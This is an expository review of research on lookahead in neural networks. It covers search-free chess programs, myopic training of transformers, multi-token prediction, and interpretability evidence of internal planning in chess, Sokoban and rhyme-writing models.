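A network can also learn to predict future positions as well as moves. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, such a network rated 653 Elo points above one that learned only which move to play. At that gap, the weaker network would be expected to score about 2% against the stronger one. The stronger network also rated 542 points above a version with tree search. This suggests that even a program that runs no search can lose a lot of strength by not representing the future.

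### Positions that search-free networks get wrong

Programs without lookahead struggle most clearly with long forced sequences. Chessformer's policy solved 93.9% of Miłosz and colleagues' 100,000 general puzzles, but only 77% of those that required a checkmate in four moves. Miłosz and colleagues' training raised these figures to 94.9% and 81%. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Leela failed 11.4% of puzzles when it used its policy alone and 0.4% when it used search.

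In 71% of the puzzles that Chessformer failed, the correct move was its second choice. A search would often catch such an error, because it also examines the second choice. Miłosz and colleagues cite an earlier study of a smaller Leela network, which found that the middle layers often identify a winning move and the last layers then replace it with a safer one.

However, fixing a program's tactics does not necessarily make it a stronger player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version on puzzles alone, it improved the most at solving them but lost roughly 260 rating points in games.

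Search-free networks also have trouble finishing games they are winning. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so their network did not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It sometimes switched between ways to win without completing any, which could lead to a draw or even a loss. To prevent this, they had Stockfish, which uses search, choose among the top five moves whenever all five looked certain to win. The network's online results therefore include a small contribution from search.

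Another problem was draws by repetition, which occur when the same position appears three times. This happened partly because the network's input included the current board but not earlier ones. The designers added a check for whether the next move would complete a repetition, but the network still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

### The horizon effect

A program that does search can still miss a loss just beyond the depth it examines. Suppose it looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and finds that it will lose a rook on the fourth. If it first gives a pointless check, the opponent has to respond, and the loss moves to the sixth. The search no longer reaches the loss, so the program evaluates the position as if the check had saved the rook. It may even give up a pawn for each further delay and then lose the rook anyway. Because of this problem, called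 the horizon effect, a short lookahead can lead a program to worsen its position as well as miss losses.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) gives an example of a chess position where a shallow search misses a coming loss. Black's king is in check, and a search two moves deep recommends moving it to the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can delay for two moves by checking with a bishop and can free the rook, but White brings its own rook across and wins at least a queen and a rook in exchange for a queen. From the original position, a search eight moves deep finds the right move, a pawn move that prevents White's advance.

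The usual remedy is to vary the search depth. Chess programs keep searching a line while captures or checks are available, and evaluate the position only once it is quiet. A good learned value function also helps, because it can lower a side's score when its rook is in danger, before the search reaches the capture.

### Planning in training and in play

Planning can help a program while it learns as well as while it plays. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a task and searches with it. During training, the search gives the network better moves to imitate and chooses the actions that generate new experience. During testing, it only chooses actions. Hamrick and colleagues switched off each use separately in control tasks, Atari video games and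 Go on a small 9×9 board.

Planning helped most during learning, when it provided better targets and better experience. Shallow searches worked as well as more elaborate ones except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning. Planning alone did not make the program generalise well to new situations. In many of these tasks, a developer could therefore switch off the search after training and lose little performance, but would lose more by leaving it out of training. Full-size Go is an exception, since AlphaGo Zero's rating was 2,130 points lower without search.

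*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measures how much training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed the program to reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search computation during play. At that rate, a program that needs to examine 225 positions per move to reach a certain strength could reach it by examining just one if it had 100 times as much training, since 15 × 15 = 225.

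Training can be traded for search only until the program examines a single position, because there is then no search left to remove. The tradeoff also does not show that training can replace foresight, because the Hex programs searched during training too. Adding more training therefore largely means doing more lookahead in advance.

### Planning depth and skill in people

Psychologists cannot switch off a person's search as cleanly as a program's, and they disagree about how much search contributes to skill. The best evidence that experts plan further comes from a version of 4-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of players that combines a simple evaluation of the board with a tree search. The results of fitting it to each player's moves indicate that experts search deeper than novices and overlook fewer features of the position. In *People use fast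 and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the model of an experienced player, based on data from people who had played for hours, searches about five moves deep.

In experiments in the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that strong and weak chess players described similar thinking when choosing a move, but strong players reconstructed positions from memory more accurately. William Chase and Herbert Simon later proposed that experts store positions as familiar patterns, which would make an expert's advantage similar to that of a well-trained network.

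Other experiments tried to disrupt search while leaving pattern recognition intact, by putting players under time pressure or making them count backwards. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in some studies these disruptions hurt experts more than novices, as one would expect if experts depend more on search. One proposed compromise is that novices become experts through better search, and experts become grandmasters through better pattern recognition.

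Strong players also seem to be better at judging when lookahead is worth the effort. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* estimates the benefit of thinking by comparing the best move in a position with the move Stockfish chooses at depth one. Players spent more time on positions where this difference was large, and the relationship was stronger among more skilled players.

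## What does a language model lose if it is trained to ignore later words?

Wu and colleagues trained language models so that no forward pass was rewarded for being useful to later ones. A small model trained this way lost little accuracy on ordinary text, but on an artificial task that required preparation, the model did hardly better than one that always answered zero. The game-playing programs in the last section, by contrast, lost their lookahead only during play and kept what they had learned from it in training.

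### How later errors change earlier computation

Most language models are transformers. At each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, in each layer of the network. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each token use the hidden states of earlier tokens.

Training measures the error of each prediction, known as the loss, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce the total. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at token j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at token i. The weights are the same at every token, but one can still calculate separately how their use at token i affects the loss at token j:

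∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ, for every i ≤ j

Ordinary training adds up all these terms. For a sequence of 64 tokens, 64 of the terms have i = j and measure how a pass affects its own prediction. Myopic training keeps these and removes the other 2,016, which have i < j and measure how a pass affects later predictions.

To do this, Wu and colleagues let each pass read a copy of the earlier hidden states that blocks adjustments from flowing back. A later pass can still learn which earlier results to look up and how to use them, but its errors cannot change what the earlier passes compute.

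In the ideal case, this training ends with weights θ̃ that minimise

ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ̃, θ) + ℓ₃(θ̃, θ̃, θ) + ⋯

over all choices of θ. In words, if earlier passes use θ̃, no other weights would give better predictions in the present pass. The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best model that meets this condition. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights under certain assumptions, including a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Real networks do not satisfy these assumptions, so experiments can only estimate the gap.

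The gap helps to distinguish two explanations for why transformers' hidden states contain information about tokens several steps ahead. In pre-caching, a pass computes something that is useful only later. For example, it might square a number in a maths problem, although the square does not help to predict the next word. With breadcrumbs, a pass computes something for its own prediction that also happens to help later. A pass that reads "Paris" might identify it as a city to predict the next word, and a pass two sentences later might reuse that result. Myopic training does not reward pre-caching, but it leaves breadcrumbs in place.

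### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching is clearly useful. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output depends on the ten previous numbers:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + ⋯ + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The network has two layers. It can solve the task if each pass computes the sine of its own number in the first layer, because a later pass can then collect ten stored sines and add them in its second layer. A pass's own answer doesn't depend on its own sine, so myopic training doesn't reward computing it. Without stored sines, the network has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single layer.

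| Loss after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are normalised by dividing by p, and a baseline model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26. At p = 0.3, normal training removed almost all of the error, while the myopic model's loss was only 18% below the baseline. At p = 1, the myopic model did no better than the baseline.

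The normally trained model prepared even when the preparation was unlikely to be useful. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later pass will use a given sine, but the loss was still only 0.096. Wu and colleagues also found that, after the first layer, a linear formula could recover the sine of the current number from the hidden state but not the sines of earlier numbers, as one would expect if each pass stores the sine of its own number.

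### The loss on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary text. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens, using the version with 124 million weights. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the estimated myopia gap is 0.12. A version that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The ordinary model's loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of 3.8%, and the myopic model's loss of 3.40 to 3.3%. Without access to earlier tokens, the loss is 5.33, which corresponds to 0.5%. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit. This suggests that most of the information a GPT-2 pass makes available to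 later passes is breadcrumbs, meaning information the pass computed to predict its own next token.

The gap could be small even with a lot of pre-caching, if the normal model lost accuracy on present tokens and gained only slightly more on later ones. To test for this, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read its past hidden states from the finished normal model, so it could use all its own computation for the present token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens reduces the normal model's accuracy on present ones very little.

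On the text of a book, the myopic model was slightly better than the normal one at the beginning of each sequence, where there were few earlier tokens to use. It fell behind later in the sequence because it lacked results that a normal model would have stored.

Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from the 70-million model upward, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest model. One possible reason is that a small network needs all its capacity to predict the next token, while a large one has some left to prepare for later ones.

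These results have two limits. Each sequence was only 64 tokens long, roughly a short paragraph, so the experiments could not measure the value of preparing for anything further away. The Pythia runs also started from models that had already gone through normal training, because the 10 million sequences available were too few to train the larger models from scratch. Myopic training might leave some useful preparation from that earlier training in place, which would make the gap look too small, or it might disrupt a network that had come to depend on preparation, which would make the gap look too large. If bigger models depend more on preparation, this disruption would also grow with size, so the trend does not establish what a large model would lose under myopic training from the start.

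### A smaller replication and a look inside a larger model

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated the comparison with much smaller models in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories. Over ten runs, the average loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, so the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the normal models did.

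This result does not fit a simple rule that the gap grows with size, but the two experiments differ in text, length of training and number of layers. The methods may also differ. As Rofin and colleagues describe it, their version blocks the adjustment at a slightly later point in the attention mechanism, so errors on later tokens also no longer train part of the process for looking up earlier results. That would handicap a myopic model more than Wu and colleagues' version does.

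The myopic models in this experiment kept basic grammar. Rofin and colleagues could identify parts of speech from their hidden states about as well as from those of the normal models. Pre-caching mattered more for a broader property, each token's position in the original story.

One artificial task shows a kind of computation that myopic training can prevent. The network reads a random sequence and must then predict which tokens most often followed the token A. A two-layer network can solve this if its first layer marks every token directly after an A and its second layer later searches for the marks. Marking a token does not help predict the next random token, so the myopic models never learned to do it and failed the task. Transformers use a similar two-layer mechanism, called an induction head, to continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

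Myopic training still leaves some preparation in place, because a network uses the same weights at every token. A computation that helps with the present prediction at some tokens may also run at others, where it is useful only later. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and they measured its effect in a normally trained model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model tracks even squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, and circuit sharing seems to contribute more to this than pre-caching does.

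Retraining a large model is expensive, so Rofin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, without retraining it. They switched off thousands of its internal features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features with unusually delayed effects were often related to computer code or to the formal structure of a text. But the features most useful for predicting tokens up to five steps beyond the next one tended to have immediate effects, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. This analysis is evidence about where a normal model's information about the future comes from, but it does not measure how much accuracy Gemma would lose under myopic training.

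### When ordinary training fails to teach foresight

Ordinary training keeps all the terms that connect a pass to later errors, but it can still produce a model that ignores the future. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple path-finding task to demonstrate this. In one version, five branches of four nodes each lead out from a start node. Suppose the start is node 12, the goal is node 31, and one of the branches runs

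12 → 47 → 5 → 88 → 31

The model receives all 20 connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal. The only connection into 31 comes from 88. The connection into 88 comes from 5, and the connection into 5 comes from 47, so the first step must be to 47.

Ordinary training makes this solution hard to learn because it uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token after receiving the correct answer up to that point. Once the model has received 47, it can predict 5 by finding the one connection that leaves 47, without using the goal. It can predict 88 and 31 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer.

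The shortcut does not work for 47, because five connections leave the start. By the time the model has learned the shortcut, its errors on 5, 88 and 31 are close to zero, so they barely adjust the computation at the start node. The model can then learn to trace the path only from whether its first step was right, and tracing the path partly correctly does not improve that step. Suppose the network could use any of ten operations for each of the three backward steps. Only one of the 1,000 combinations would find the right branch, and the other 999 would not show which operation to change.

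Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 of these graphs: a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a transformer that had already learned from ordinary text; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, each found the path about 20% of the time, the same rate as choosing among the five branches at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that branch to its end at least 99.5% of the time, even if it led away from the goal.

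The researchers then tried two remedies. Teacherless training replaces the correct answer in the input with placeholder tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Reversed training keeps the correct answer in the input but has the model produce the path from goal to start, so each step needs only a simple lookup.

| Training method, five branches | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
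|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Teacherless | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

Teacherless training raised GPT-2 Large from chance to almost perfect accuracy. In these runs, it learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as if it were working backwards from the goal. But the method is unreliable. The two models trained from scratch could not fit even the training examples, and GPT-2 Large scored zero on graphs with 20 branches or with much longer paths. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that the method worked inconsistently.

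Reversed training works much more reliably, but the designer has to supply a little of the foresight by knowing in advance which order makes the task easy. For three-digit addition, where it helps to write the last digit first, both remedies let a small transformer learn from fewer examples than it needed with ordinary training, and reversal helped more.

Removing the shortcut is not enough if nothing replaces the lost training signal. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step of the path, it still scored 18.9%. Training on the later nodes helps when the model cannot predict them through a shortcut, because they are the intermediate results of the backward search.

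This task also shows how average loss can understate the effect of myopia. A model that guesses among five branches has an expected loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on the first step and almost none on the others. If that step appeared once in a 64-token passage, it would add only 0.025 to the average loss, about a fifth of GPT-2's myopia gap. Yet the model would get the whole answer wrong four times out of five. A model can therefore have a small myopia gap on ordinary text and still be much worse at tasks where a few early choices decide the result.

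It is unclear how common such tasks are in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories with plot twists have the same structure, because an author has to plan the explanation before writing the surprise, but they did not test this or try models larger than GPT-2 Large. They also note that a model with suitable earlier training might solve the path task. A model that writes out the backward search before answering would avoid the problem, as a later section discusses. The next section considers evidence that some models trained to predict one token at a time do plan, for example by choosing a rhyme before they write the line.

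### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more practical way to encourage foresight. At each position, the network predicts the next k tokens at once, using a separate output for each. Training minimises the average loss over all k outputs, and k = 1 is ordinary training. The model can generate text with just the next-token output, in which case the extra outputs are used only during training.

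In the path example, the second output at the start node has to predict 5 before the model has received 47, so the model cannot simply look up the connection that leaves 47.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this method on graphs with two branches, using transformers with 16 million parameters. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at chance (50%) no matter how many examples the model saw. When the model was trained to predict one extra token, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

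They then changed the graph so that the path branched at every node and the model could no longer find later steps by a simple lookup. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so avoiding the shortcut cannot be its only benefit.

Huang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the simplest case, a path with a start, a middle and an end. The second output has to predict the end node, which is already in the input. This gives the network's first layer a clear training signal to find the end node. The second layer can then find the node that leads to it, which is the correct first step. In ordinary training, neither layer is useful until the other one works, so the signal for each is much less clear. Their proof covers only a simplified two-layer transformer,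 but they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five branches.

The benefit varies a lot between tasks. Huang and colleagues also tested Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, and 3-SAT, in which it must set variables to true or false so that every logical condition in a list holds.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown accuracy | 3-SAT accuracy |
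|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

Both tasks require the model to find most of the solution before it writes the first token, yet predicting seven tokens added less than five percentage points on Countdown and 77 on 3-SAT. Even when a task requires a plan, multi-token prediction is evidently valuable only if it gives the network a signal from which it can learn to make one.

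On ordinary text, multi-token prediction can make small models worse. *KORMo* (2025), which describes the development of a Korean language model, compared it with ordinary training, using a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. Ordinary training led to a higher average score. The paper suggests that small models may struggle with the more complex training task, and notes that the largest models train on far more text.

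*Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025) found a similar result with GPT2-XL, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Predicting four tokens at once lowered its average accuracy on a set of language tests from 43.3% to 42.5% and raised its next-token loss by about 0.09. Pushing a model of this size to consider later tokens can therefore hurt its predictions on ordinary text nearly as much as myopic training hurt the smaller GPT-2, whose loss rose by 0.12.

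The subject of a later sentence is often easier to predict than its exact words, so it may be better to train a model on a less detailed picture of the future. The same paper's own method trains a model to predict a representation of the next four tokens as a group. This raised average accuracy to 45.0% and lowered the next-token loss by about 0.04 compared with ordinary training. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists other methods based on this idea, which train a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens, the next concept, or a compressed summary of later text.

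*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction improves reasoning most in larger models, and gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. This fits the finding that the myopia gap grows with model size in Pythia, since a larger network has more capacity to spare for later tokens. But multi-token prediction can also speed up text generation, so a developer's decision to use it is weak evidence that it improves foresight.

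## Do networks that output one step at a time plan ahead inside?

A network that outputs only the next move or word may first work out later ones internally. Leela's policy network, for example, plays strong chess with one forward pass per move. If it looks ahead within that pass, its rating is a poor guide to how well a cognitively myopic system would play. Researchers have found evidence of internal lookahead in Leela, in networks that solve the puzzle game Sokoban and, less consistently, in language models.

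### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers can look for a plan by training a probe, a small separate model, on a network's hidden states recorded over many inputs. The probe learns to predict something from those states, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If it predicts that move accurately on new inputs, the hidden states contain information about it.

But the network may not use this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning.

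To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change a hidden state partway through the computation, let the rest run as normal, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They may copy in a hidden state from a run on a different input (activation patching), set part of the state to zero (ablation), or add a pattern that represents some concept (steering). A large enough change can disrupt any network, so a good experiment also includes control interventions that should have little effect.

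Probing can make two signals look similarly important even when editing them has very different effects on a network's actions. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained one probe to predict the direction in which each box would move and another to predict the player's own route. The box probe scored 86 and the route probe 72, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But when the team edited the hidden states to change each prediction, the network's action followed the edit in 49% of cases for the boxes and only 7% for the player's route.

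### What counts as planning

Studies also differ in what they require before they call something planning:

- Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require that an agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.
- Taufeeque and colleagues separate plans from search. A network has a plan if a simple probe can read its future actions from the hidden state and if editing that state changes those actions. It searches only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best.
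- Hanna and Ameisen require two effects in a language model. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Suppose a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this causes it to write "Austin" two words later. That is forward planning. In backward planning, the later word determines an earlier one, as when a model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". The Austin example is unlikely to involve backward planning, because the word in between is "is" whatever the capital may be.

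### Lookahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own hidden state in each of the 15 layers.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight sacrifice makes sense only if White has foreseen the rook move.

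For each puzzle, the researchers created a second position with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's, to target computations that Leela does and the weaker network doesn't. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the hidden state of a single square with the one from the changed position.

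The destination of White's second move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching that square in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square with the changed piece, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

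Leela seems to pass information from the later move's square back to the first move's square, partly through a single connection in its attention mechanism. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to cut a 50% probability to 18%. The researchers also blocked the parts of the network that compute where a piece could go from its future square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. A probe on Leela identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

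These effects are large, but they do not measure how much playing strength Leela would lose without lookahead. Lookahead was especially likely to matter in these puzzles, and patching gives the network misleading information as well as removing correct information. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play, so they did not show that Leela compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the chess network Leela plans ahead. In 609 positions where Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probability, disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although the signal for the fourth was weak.

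The lookahead depended heavily on the type of position, and patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when the player did not also use those squares. This is odd for a program that works through a line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been obvious. Cruz could not rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

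Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined 8,648 puzzles where the last layers overrode a winning move found in a middle layer. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so lookahead was still working. The rejected moves were mostly forcing ones, often sacrifices.

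When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same change raised its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. Mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks foresight. A network may also be using foresight on the tasks it solves, so its success is weak evidence that those tasks don't require any.

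### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban players need to plan ahead because they can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and one placed on a target too early can block the others.

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. studied networks of the same design. Each network carries a memory from one step to the next and runs its three layers three times before each action. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in search program or model of the game's rules.

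Bush and colleagues used probes to read the direction in which the agent would next enter each square of the board or push a box off it. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one.

To test whether these routes guided the agent, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. They edited the hidden state to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to point the agent towards the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made random edits of similar size.

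| Success rate of edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits usually changed the agent's whole course of action, which is strong evidence that it was following the plan the probes had found. In a 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

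In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how much the plan helps the network. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, stored parts of the agent's or the boxes' future paths. When they erased the memory of these "path channels" at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

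The experiment removed only the network's ability to carry a plan from one step to the next. The network could still make a new plan at every step, so a fully myopic network, with no lookahead at all, might do worse. But a network trained from the start without this memory might have found other ways to solve the puzzles.

The network also makes short-sighted mistakes when it has too little time to plan. In levels where placing the first box could block the rest, it pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. Making it stand still for six steps at the start prevented this mistake and raised the success rate across levels by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network had learned to gain some of this time on its own by walking in circles before making an irreversible move.

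The two teams disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think its method resembles a search that extends several routes at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, but they had low confidence in this result. Their later study describes a simpler way to choose between plans. Obstacles create negative signals that travel back along a route and erase its last steps, while stronger routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. The network seems to choose among alternatives, but perhaps without estimating the total reward from each.

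### Rhymes chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke down its internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

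When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, it wrote a sensible line about a meadow that led up to "green" as its last word, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

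This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's requirements. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. The experiment also does not show how well the model would rhyme without a plan, since it might still find a suitable word at the end of the line.

Smaller open models seem to plan ahead. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on couplets. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first. When they changed the stored sound, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so it was planning ahead.

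To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines the model wrote before and after this change. If the model had planned for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme from the line written after the change. It was about equally likely to produce it from either line. The larger models occasionally prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but rarely planned further ahead.

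Planning one word ahead was more common. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned noun made the models less likely to choose "an". It had almost no effect when the right word was "a", which is more common in English.

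A related task shows what a model loses without this small amount of foresight. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often calculate that one dog was left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog", choosing the verb without accounting for the number that would follow it.

Size does not guarantee that a model plans further ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the ending to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line, and patching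 the hidden state at that word did change their rhymes.

The 63% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The contrast between the models is much clearer. Ma and Rui report that an earlier steering study found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word too.

On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a simple guess based on word frequency. Any foresight in these models appears to be specific to tasks that call for it. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found no general planning mechanism in Qwen-3, only separate ones for particular tasks. Other studies they describe reported planning after finding the topic of a coming paragraph or the attributes of a coming story in a model's hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen's criteria also require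 evidence that this information shaped what the model wrote, which those studies did not provide.

None of these experiments tested a current frontier model. They suggest that a myopic version of a mid-sized open model would make some grammatical errors and lose a few well-prepared phrases, but could still write many rhyming couplets. A model that plans whole lines might lose more.

### How predicting the next step can teach foresight

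Training on the next step alone can produce some foresight because the people or programs that generated the training data often planned ahead. Working out their plan makes their next step easier to predict.

In the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a commenter writing as one of the Anthropic researchers gives a small example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An", a model has to anticipate that the next word starts with a vowel.

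More generally, a model can predict the next word by considering each plan that the writer might have:

P(next word) = Σ P(plan) × P(next word | plan)

where every probability also depends on the text so far. Suppose that "an" follows in 20% of similar sentences. A model that relies on this frequency has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, when the word is "an". A model that is 95% sure the writer means "astronomer", and otherwise falls back on the 20%, gives "an" a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. Its loss is only 0.04. Foresight has reduced the error on the present word, even though the training never rewarded the model for preparing the next one.

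Leela learned from a planner more literally, because its policy network imitates the results of tree search. In the puzzle above, such a search would pick the knight sacrifice because it had found the checkmate that follows. A network can imitate such choices by memorising patterns, but working out the moves ahead would help it in positions it has never seen. The Sokoban networks had no planner to imitate. They learned to plan because their rewards included a large bonus for finishing the level, which they could not earn by placing each box as soon as possible.

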